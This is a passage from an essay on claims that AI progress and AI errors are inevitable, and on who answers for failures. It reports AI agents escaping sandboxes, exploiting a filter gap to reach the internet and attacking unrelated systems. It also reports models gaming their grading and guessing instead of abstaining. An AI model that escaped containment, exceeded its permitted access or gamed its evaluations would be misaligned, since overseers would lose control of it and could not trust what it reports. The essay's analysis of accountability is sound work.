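Amodei's position is narrower, and it changed during 2026. In January, he wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". The blogger Zvi quotes the passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology* and objects that Amodei could see a path only to "a slight moderation".

Amodei argued that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to make them stop. This supports the claim that no country can stop AI alone. He also argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it can almost be said to emerge spontaneously from data and computing power. That comes close to describing AI as a natural hazard, because it leaves out the company that has to pay for both and start a training run. According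 to SiliconANGLE (2026), the same essay described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and said that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". The second phrase does not identify who will hand over that power.

By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The limits would need the rest of the industry and some help from government, and the agreement with authoritarian governments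 would need China to take part.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is hard to reconcile with his view in January, unless a year or two doesn't count as substantial slowing.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But he rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China. His position amounts to saying that AI will advance unless governments act together. Governments have barely begun to do so, although he notes that the White House has taken steps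 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Saying that a pause in AI development is infeasible is different from saying that it is undesirable. The difference matters because someone who thinks a pause would be a mistake has little reason to look for ways to make it work.

### Two companies and a race

Competition can keep two companies racing even if both would rather slow down. The numbers in this table are invented, and a higher number is better for the company.

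| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

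The result depends on the payoffs, which people can change. If a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 points on racing, A gets only 2 points by racing against a rival that slows down and 0 by racing against one that doesn't, so it does better by slowing down in both cases. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise argues that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and that regulations reward some uses of a technology and punish others.

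Fear of an accident also changes the numbers. Suppose there is no penalty, but winning the race is worth only 2 because the winner might lose control of its own system. Each company then prefers to slow down if the other does, and races only if the other races. They no longer need a penalty to slow down, but each needs to know what the other is doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help here, since he describes them as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Whether they would be enough depends on how dangerous the executives really believe their systems are.

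The people an AI failure would hurt are not players in the game this table describes, so their losses count only if a regulator or court makes the companies pay for them. The families living below the dam at Buffalo Creek were in much the same position.

### "Someone else would have done it"

A company in such a race may say that if it hadn't built a dangerous system, a rival would have. This may be true of AI systems in general, but people usually complain about a particular one. If Pittston had stayed away from Buffalo Creek, another company might well have mined the coal there, but it wouldn't necessarily have built a dam from a sketch.

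The excuse also leads to an implausible conclusion. If competition excuses each of five companies because the other four would have gone ahead, then nobody is responsible for what the five did together.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a better version of the argument in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can get a job developing them. If he refuses, a more eager man will take it and work faster. Williams used the example to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that only consequences matter. He thought it should also matter to George what he himself does. Amodei's argument for Anthropic resembles the argument for taking the job. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it matters how they build it, and that a careful company can lead the others to copy its precautions.

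Even if this argument justifies building AI, it makes the company more accountable for how it does so. George could defend taking the job only if he worked more slowly or more carefully than the other man would have, and if someone could check that he did.

Competition can still reduce blame, because stopping is harder for a company that would lose its staff and investors than for one that would lose nothing. But a company under that pressure can support rules that would relieve it, and people can judge the excuse partly by whether the company does so. Zvi complains that Anthropic has argued against narrowly targeted rules, including SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and eventually said it would probably do more good than harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei lists laws that Anthropic later supported in California,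 New York and Illinois, and asks for binding federal regulation.

### Technologies that people held back

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, collected examples of restraint with other technologies in a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. In the 1970s biologists organised a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then worked under guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Even without a treaty, most countries have not pursued the genetic modification of humans, though it might give them an advantage.

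Some of this restraint may have been a mistake, particularly the vaccine ban, but it shows that people can hold back valuable technologies for decades. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that none of these technologies offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, but by their own account nuclear weapons did. More than eighty years after the first test, nine countries have them. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections, alliances and threats have helped keep the number low.

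The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly reassuring. Nobody managed to prevent the first one, the nine countries that now have them are enough for a catastrophe, and software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium. But the history of nuclear weapons is evidence against the idea that every country that could gain from a powerful technology will eventually build it.

Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, grants that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but objects that Barnett and colleagues, in the Mechanize essay, ignore the possibility that this could change. He may be right, but the possibility alone doesn't show how to improve coordination. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, defends the more modest aim of differential technological development, which means advancing protective or useful technologies ahead of dangerous ones. This requires only that people can influence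 the order and timing of inventions. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and the word "roughly" allows for some influence of this kind.

Restraint could also backfire. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists several ways, such as yielding ground to authoritarian governments, provoking a political backlash and creating an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that could harm a society unprepared for it. It still concludes that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference.

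### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and that OpenAI was moving resources to safety.

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in its sandbox's filters and used it to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and said that it would not restart the training run in question. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After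 Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems told the Associated Press "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) described the delay as part of a wider push in the industry to slow down.

Training stopped because people at OpenAI decided to stop it, so the pauses refute the claim that AI advances whatever anyone does, at least for one company and a few days. They don't prove that a company could stop for a year. Eleven days gave rivals little time to get ahead, and OpenAI could go on serving its customers because the September pause did not affect ChatGPT. The pauses also don't show that AI as a whole slowed down, since other companies could keep training.

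OpenAI's motives are also uncertain. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman had discussed a joint pause with rival companies. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The shortage didn't necessarily cause the pause later that month, but a company gives up less by pausing training when it needs the computers to serve customers anyway.

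Anthropic's delay in training its next model is somewhat better evidence that a company can slow down without an accident forcing it to. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off pre-training, the first main stage of training, until at least January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research to improve later ones. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage.

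Neither company would slow down alone in the prisoner's dilemma, so the real payoffs must differ from those in the table. Perhaps the executives fear an accident more than the table reflects, or expect their rivals to slow down too. Karpf notes, less flatteringly, that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. Karpf also doubts that the industry should police itself at all. OpenAI had promised to resume training only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", but OpenAI itself decided when it was confident.

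### Does alarm help people prepare?

Describing AI harms as natural hazards has a practical defence. People who hear a tsunami siren should run before they find out what caused the wave. If AI is about to eliminate many jobs, a frightening comparison may likewise move governments faster than a careful account of who is building what. Amodei wrote in January that he was trying to "jolt people awake". In June he said that he warns about job losses so that policymakers and companies have "the best chance to adapt and respond".

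But a siren works because people already know to run uphill. People who hear about an AI "tsunami" have no such instruction to follow. The metaphor may even make the harm seem less preventable, as images of widespread destruction did in the earthquake experiments. Amodei himself warned in his January essay that believing doom is inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Believing that nobody can stop the "tsunami" could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

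Alarming warnings also make people suspicious of whoever gives them. Amodei wrote in June that the most powerful AI systems might one day look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, argues that such fears "conveniently" crush his competition. Readers who can't check a warning have to decide whether to trust the person giving it, and an AI executive has an obvious interest in the outcome.

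A warning can be just as alarming and still name a cause. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Although this wording doesn't mention who does the training, a regulator could use it to ask a developer how it grades its models, how often it has caught them cheating and what it changed afterwards.

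If Christiano has named the wrong cause, a government that fixed the grading would feel safer than it was. Some dangers also have no known cause. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, called for "appropriate fear" in *Import AI 431* (2025) because something complex is happening inside AI systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. But a developer that admits it doesn't understand its product still acknowledges that the product is its own, so people can ask why it is selling it.

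### Forecasts that assume decisions

Forecasts can make AI look inevitable without any metaphor. Many rely on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power. Suppose, to simplify, that a model makes 10 per cent fewer errors each time its developer doubles the computing power. After three doublings it makes about 27 per cent fewer errors, because 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 0.73. If the developer adds no computing power, the law predicts no improvement. The law doesn't predict how much computing power anyone will buy.

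Amodei wrote in June that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in AI's abilities "with increasing computing power". He added that if the laws continue for only a year or two longer, AI will probably reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The second statement doesn't mention the companies that would have to keep buying computers. In January he had described progress as "a smooth, unyielding increase". Lockwood, who quotes the phrase, compares this use of scaling laws to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so that it still holds.

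A smooth trend can result from many decisions. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles became more accurate because particular people and institutions wanted accuracy and worked for it, not through some natural course of technology. The dam above Buffalo Creek probably also rose fairly smoothly, since trucks kept tipping waste onto it. A resident could have used its past heights to forecast next year's quite accurately, as long as nobody decided to stop the dumping.

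Forecasters may have good reasons to expect companies to keep buying computers, but those purchases are still decisions. Forecasters can make this clear by stating the assumption, for example by writing "if companies keep increasing computing power at the present rate". Stating it matters most when the forecaster runs an AI company and so, unlike a weather forecaster, is partly predicting their own conduct.

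## If some AI errors cannot be eliminated, who answers for them?

Claims that AI errors are inevitable have better support than claims that AI progress is inevitable. The bank is right if it tells its customer that every chatbot sometimes gives wrong answers, but that doesn't explain why this chatbot gave her this advice about her mortgage. Showing that this error had to occur, at this rate and in this use, requires separate evidence about what the developer and the bank could have done differently.

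### A truth that every model gets wrong

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, the computer scientists Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) tried to prove that nobody can eliminate hallucinations. Their method was diagonalisation, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. A toy version of the argument uses just three models and three yes-or-no questions.

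| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Invented truth | no | no | yes |

The last row reverses the answers in bold. Model A is therefore wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same method works for any number of models, provided there are enough questions. Xu and colleagues apply it to infinite lists of models and questions, and they count every stage of a model's training as a separate model. More training doesn't help, because the better-trained model is already on the list. A variation on the method makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

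But the recipe defines the truth to contradict the models' answers, whereas the terms of a mortgage don't depend on what a chatbot says about them. The proof shows that no model can be right under every possible version of the truth, but it doesn't show that models must fail on mortgages, or how often they fail on anything.

Xu and colleagues also identify real tasks that are too long for existing models. There are more than a million ways to write a string of 20 letters using only *a* and *b*, and each extra letter doubles the number, so at some length a model will fail to list them all. But a model can fail on infinitely many questions and still rarely fail in practice. If it failed only on questions longer than a million words, people might never ask it one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply in its title.

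The proof also depends on models having to answer. Xu and colleagues define a hallucination as any departure from the single correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as an error too. They later relax this definition and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) likewise treats systems that may abstain separately from systems that must answer.

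Xu and colleagues conclude from their proof that a language model can't be trusted to make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as a knowledge base or human control. They also say that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply to a model that draws on external knowledge. So a bank whose chatbot looked up the terms of each mortgage couldn't cite the theorem in its defence.

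### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. No pattern in the text reveals a stranger's birthday, so a base model that has not learned the date will often produce a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things you have seen only once is a guide to how much you haven't seen. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training data mention them often.

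But developers don't have to release a base model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be poor at conversation, but it shows that hallucinations are not inevitable. The practical problem remains, since a general chatbot has to determine whether it can answer each question correctly.

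The two papers are compatible. In both, a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, and neither shows that a model can answer every question correctly.

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing after further training because of how developers test them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

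OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 52%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining to answer scores 0. A model that is 75 per cent sure can expect 0.75 − (0.25 × 3) = 0 points from answering, so it should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. The right penalty depends on the use. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), points out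 that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift.

Announcing the penalty alone was not enough. In the 2026 study, four leading models from late 2025 were told that a wrong answer would lose them 3 or 9 points, and all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, and blaming the tests is convenient for a company that trains models. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent AI testing firm, agrees that such grading encourages guessing, but says the incentive affects both the models and "the labs training them". A developer can decide how much weight to give its leaderboard rank. In a fair summary, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that fundamental limits guarantee some errors, and that grading and training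 add to them.

The OpenAI post also helps anyone who wants the company to explain itself. It lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" and "Hallucinations are a mysterious glitch in modern language models" as misconceptions, so OpenAI could hardly describe a false answer from ChatGPT as a glitch that nobody understands.

### Forty wrong answers or 590

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often models guess when they don't know, using factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. It defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined.

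In results from about the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, giving wrong answers to about 4 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon came next, at 11 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026).

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly, a rate of 59 per cent means about 207 wrong answers among the other 350. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so it had fewer chances to guess than most. Still, with the same 650 correct answers, a model with Argon's rate would give 14 wrong answers instead of 207.

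The rate can also change quickly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that it fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. Google may have had to give up something else to achieve this, but the older rate was evidently not a fixed property of language models.

An error rate means little unless readers know how it was measured. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the company had changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2 to 2 per cent on launch day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the model's performance. A bank that says its chatbot is wrong "only 2 per cent of the time" should have to state which questions it tested and whether it counted those the chatbot declined to answer.

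### What caution costs

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by leaving questions unanswered. Artificial Analysis reports that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier round of the test, at 1 per cent. In the November results, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, although Argon guessed less often.

In a 2026 study, Kalai and colleagues measured this downside. They had each model answer a question twice and check whether its answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the model declined to answer. For Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores imply the following results per 1,000 questions.

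| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 710 | 280 | 10 |
| With the consistency check | 610 | 90 | 300 |

The check prevented 190 wrong answers but lost 100 right ones. It is worth using if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one (100 ÷ 190 ≈ 0.53). In a pub quiz, there is no penalty for a wrong answer, so the check only loses points. With mortgages, the check is probably worth using, because a customer might lose her house over a wrong answer, while a right one might save her an afternoon.

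A model that withholds doubtful answers can lose many more valid ones if it is bad at telling which of its answers are wrong. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing errors from 25 to 5 per cent meant discarding 52 per cent of the valid answers. The simulated model was well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched how often it was right. But a model that is 75 per cent confident about every answer, and right three times out of four, is also perfectly calibrated, and its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

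A chatbot can also harm people by declining to answer. Someone who gets "I don't know" at three in the morning may take advice from a worse source. The bank could reduce this harm by passing such questions to an employee, but it closed the helpline, so customers have nobody to ask when the chatbot declines.

### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that some accidents are inevitable. He wrote it partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted.

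Perrow thought that serious accidents are unavoidable, or "normal", in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot follow. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that reorganising a system does not easily solve the problem, because decentralising it loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising it does the opposite. The guide predicts more normal accidents as AI takes on broader roles, because operators will find the systems harder to understand.

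The theory doesn't fit the bank's chatbot very well. A customer who gets a wrong answer usually has days to check it before signing anything, so the coupling is loose. The theory would fit better if the bank let one AI agent read customers' emails and change their records, and let a second agent move money based on those records. A misread email could then empty an account before any employee saw it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who applies Perrow to an AI deployment has to identify the system's interactions, not just call it complex.

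Perrow did not treat every disaster as a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he concluded that the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and the explosion at Chernobyl involved serious managerial failures and were not inevitable. Buffalo Creek surely belongs with them, since the company built its dam from a sketch, without a proper engineering analysis.

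Even Three Mile Island has another explanation. A presidential commission attributed it to deficiencies in how the nuclear industry and its regulator approached safety. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adds that staff had spent years improvising workarounds for small faults, and that these gradually became standard practice. People may resort to workarounds when a system is too complex to understand, so this explanation doesn't refute Perrow, but it does identify decisions that managers could have made differently.

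Other researchers studied "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology and have few accidents. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) draws on their work to argue that, in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must work as one of these organisations. He starts from the observation that "Every AI system is deployed by a human organization." Good safety records show that organisations can affect how long they go without an accident. They can't prove that an accident will never happen, so Perrow may still be right about the very long run.

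Perrow argued that society should abandon nuclear power and restrict some other technologies because their accidents were unavoidable and could be catastrophic. He did not use inevitability to excuse their operators. The same reasoning applies to a known error rate. A bank that calls its chatbot's errors inevitable admits that it expected them, so it can be asked what it did to prepare.

### The responsibility gap

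In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products. But a learning machine may behave in ways its maker could not predict, so "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (Matthias, quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

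*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the replies. "Fatalists", among whom it counts Matthias, think that nobody can close the gap. "Deflationists" think that existing institutions can cope with it. Others have tried to divide the problem or repair it:

- Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An official may have to explain a failure in public, for example, even if nobody is to blame for it.
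- John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but no suitable person exists. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite his worry that people will turn to scapegoats as corporations take advantage of such gaps.
- Daniel Tigard emphasises responsibility for putting things right in future.
- Trystan Goetze argues for vicarious responsibility, somewhat as parents take responsibility for a window their child has broken.

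Matthias is right that a developer cannot predict each answer its model will give, but the developer and the bank can predict roughly how many will be wrong. Suppose the bank's tests find errors in 1 per cent of answers to mortgage questions, and customers ask 50,000 of these questions a year. The bank doesn't know which customers will receive bad advice, but it should expect about 500 wrong answers. It chooses whether to accept that number, which is enough to make it accountable for the decision.

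This reply works only for kinds of error that testing can reveal. If the developer and the bank both tested carefully, and the chatbot then failed in a way nobody had seen before, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Both companies would still owe the customer an explanation, and some legal rules would make one of them pay even without fault.

Some gaps in responsibility come from contracts more than from machines that learn. The developer may say that the bank chose to use its model for mortgages, and the bank may say that it only bought what the developer sold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes that dividing responsibility can provide useful checks when each party's role and powers are clear, but becomes a weakness when no party is responsible for consequential work. Before the launch, the bank and the developer could have agreed on who would test the chatbot's mortgage advice and who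 could switch it off.

### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes several people could be blamed, but the blame falls on the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Three Mile Island was one of her examples. Much of the early blame went to the operators, who had cut back the emergency cooling water while the relief valve was open. They thought the valve had closed because a light on their control panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made a mistake, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information.

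A bank could create a crumple zone by hiring someone to check its chatbot's answers. If she has to approve 2,000 answers in an eight-hour shift, she has about 14 seconds for each. The bank can truthfully say that a person reviews all advice, and when a bad answer gets through, she is the one who approved it. The experiments on AI-human teams suggest that observers may well assign her more responsibility than they would if she were working with a person instead of a chatbot.

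Customers can end up in the same position. A "Check important information" notice under the chat window makes the customer the last person who could have caught the error. That is reasonable if she can check the answer against a clear page of terms, but not if the chatbot is her only source for them.

The person nearest to a failure is sometimes at fault. An employee who sees a clear warning and dismisses it to finish early should have to answer for that. An inquiry has to establish what she could see, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to stop the system in order to tell her apart from a scapegoat.

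### Which decisions were still open?

A practical way to test a claim that an error was inevitable is to ask which decisions were still open once people knew the error was likely. At least five decisions were still open in the case of the bank's chatbot.

| Decision | Who could make it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer, and the bank when it adapted the model | Could the chatbot look up the terms and decline when unsure? |
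| Release | The developer and the bank | What error rate did they accept, and on what test? |
| Setting | The bank | Why use it for mortgages, and why close the helpline? |
| Warning | The developer and the bank | Did customers learn how often it was wrong, and could they check? |
| Compensation | The bank, and the developer under their contract | Was there money and a simple procedure for people who lost out? |

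The last row matters even if nobody could have improved the other four. A bank that expects 500 wrong answers a year can set money aside for the customers who act on them. If it waits for each customer to sue, it is choosing to make those customers pay for its savings on staff.

Releasing a chatbot that makes mistakes can be the right decision. If the bank's telephone staff gave wrong advice 2 per cent of the time and the chatbot that replaced them does so 1 per cent of the time, the bank has halved the error rate. It should get credit for that, but it still has to explain what it does for the customers who get wrong advice. It should also check whether the chatbot's errors are worse or harder to notice. An adviser who sounds unsure prompts a customer to ask somebody else, whereas a chatbot may state a false figure without any sign of doubt.

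The test has a loophole, because a company that never measures its error rate can say it didn't know. The question should therefore cover errors that reasonable testing would have revealed, much as courts ask what a defendant could have foreseen. Otherwise, the developer that publishes a 59 per cent guessing rate would be held more accountable than one that never measured its own.

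## Who answered for four AI failures, and how were they described?

The bank and its chatbot are invented, so nobody can look up what happened afterwards. With real failures, readers can compare the words people used at the time, the decisions investigators later found, and the people who had to pay, resign or answer questions. The four cases here are England's exam grades in 2020, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, the chatbot Grok, and an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government portal.

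England's exam regulator used a statistical formula, and the Australian government did little more than divide annual incomes by 26, so neither of the first two systems was AI in the modern sense. But people blamed a machine in both cases, and enough years have passed to see who answered for the failures.

### The "mutant algorithm"

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades another way and to keep their distribution as close as possible to previous years'. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so in all but small groups it used the rankings and discarded the grades.

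Suppose 20 pupils at a school took chemistry A-level, the exam that decides university places, and 10 per cent of the school's chemistry pupils had received an A in the previous three years. After adjusting for this year's pupils' earlier exam results, the formula would award about two As, to the pupils ranked first and second. If the teachers thought five pupils deserved an A, three of them would miss out, however good their work was. In very small groups the formula relied on the teachers' grades instead, which helped private schools because they have more small classes.

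Ofqual's formula lowered 39.1 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, and about 3.5 per cent of all submitted grades fell by two grades or more. Pupils received their results on 13 August and protested. Four days after the results, the government let them keep the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades.

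A mutation is an accident of nature, but this formula did roughly what Williamson had asked for. He had decided that grades should look like those of earlier years, and teachers had been more generous than earlier examiners, so some grades had to come down. The decision had a reasonable purpose. Under the teachers' grades, about 38 per cent of entries got an A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019, which was unfair to pupils from other years. A minister could have defended the policy on those grounds or admitted that it was a mistake, but calling the algorithm a mutant did neither.

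A committee of MPs questioned Ofqual on 2 September. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had cancelled them without consulting it further. By then Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, had resigned, and Johnson had removed the most senior civil servant in the education department. Collier bore some responsibility, since her organisation designed the formula. But Williamson, who set its aim, kept his job for another year and received a knighthood in 2022.

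### Robodebt

Australia adjusts many welfare payments every fortnight based on what recipients report earning. From the mid-2010s, its Department of Human Services looked for overpayments by comparing those reports with annual incomes from the tax office. It assumed that people earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her income for the year is $13,000, or an average of $500 a fortnight. The system would therefore count $500 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and the department would bill her unless she could produce payslips that might be several years old.

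Officials had averaged incomes before, but an employee had usually looked into each case. The new scheme removed most of those checks, and the department went from about 20,000 interventions a year to about 20,000 a week. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging incomes this way was not consistent with the law.

Critics of the government's "Online Compliance Intervention" called it "Robodebt", which became its common name. The name was effective in campaigning, but it made a robot sound like the culprit. A clerk could have made the same unlawful calculation by hand. Automation mattered because it let the department repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times without an employee there to notice.

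In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in May 2020 it promised refunds. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of that.

A royal commission, which can compel people to testify and hand over documents, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She had heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the government pursued them for debts. She criticised ministers and officials by name, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who she found had allowed the cabinet to be misled when he was social services minister. He rejected the finding. In a sealed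 chapter, Holmes referred people for possible civil or criminal proceedings.

The consequences for individuals were slow and fairly mild. In 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials had broken the civil service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could not penalise those who had already left, who included two former heads of department. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, then changed its mind in February 2025 after its own watchdog criticised how it had reached the decision. That September the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The victims deserved the money, but it came from taxpayers, not from anyone who had designed or defended the scheme. (The Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud,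 has much in common with Robodebt.)

### The chatbot that "apologised"

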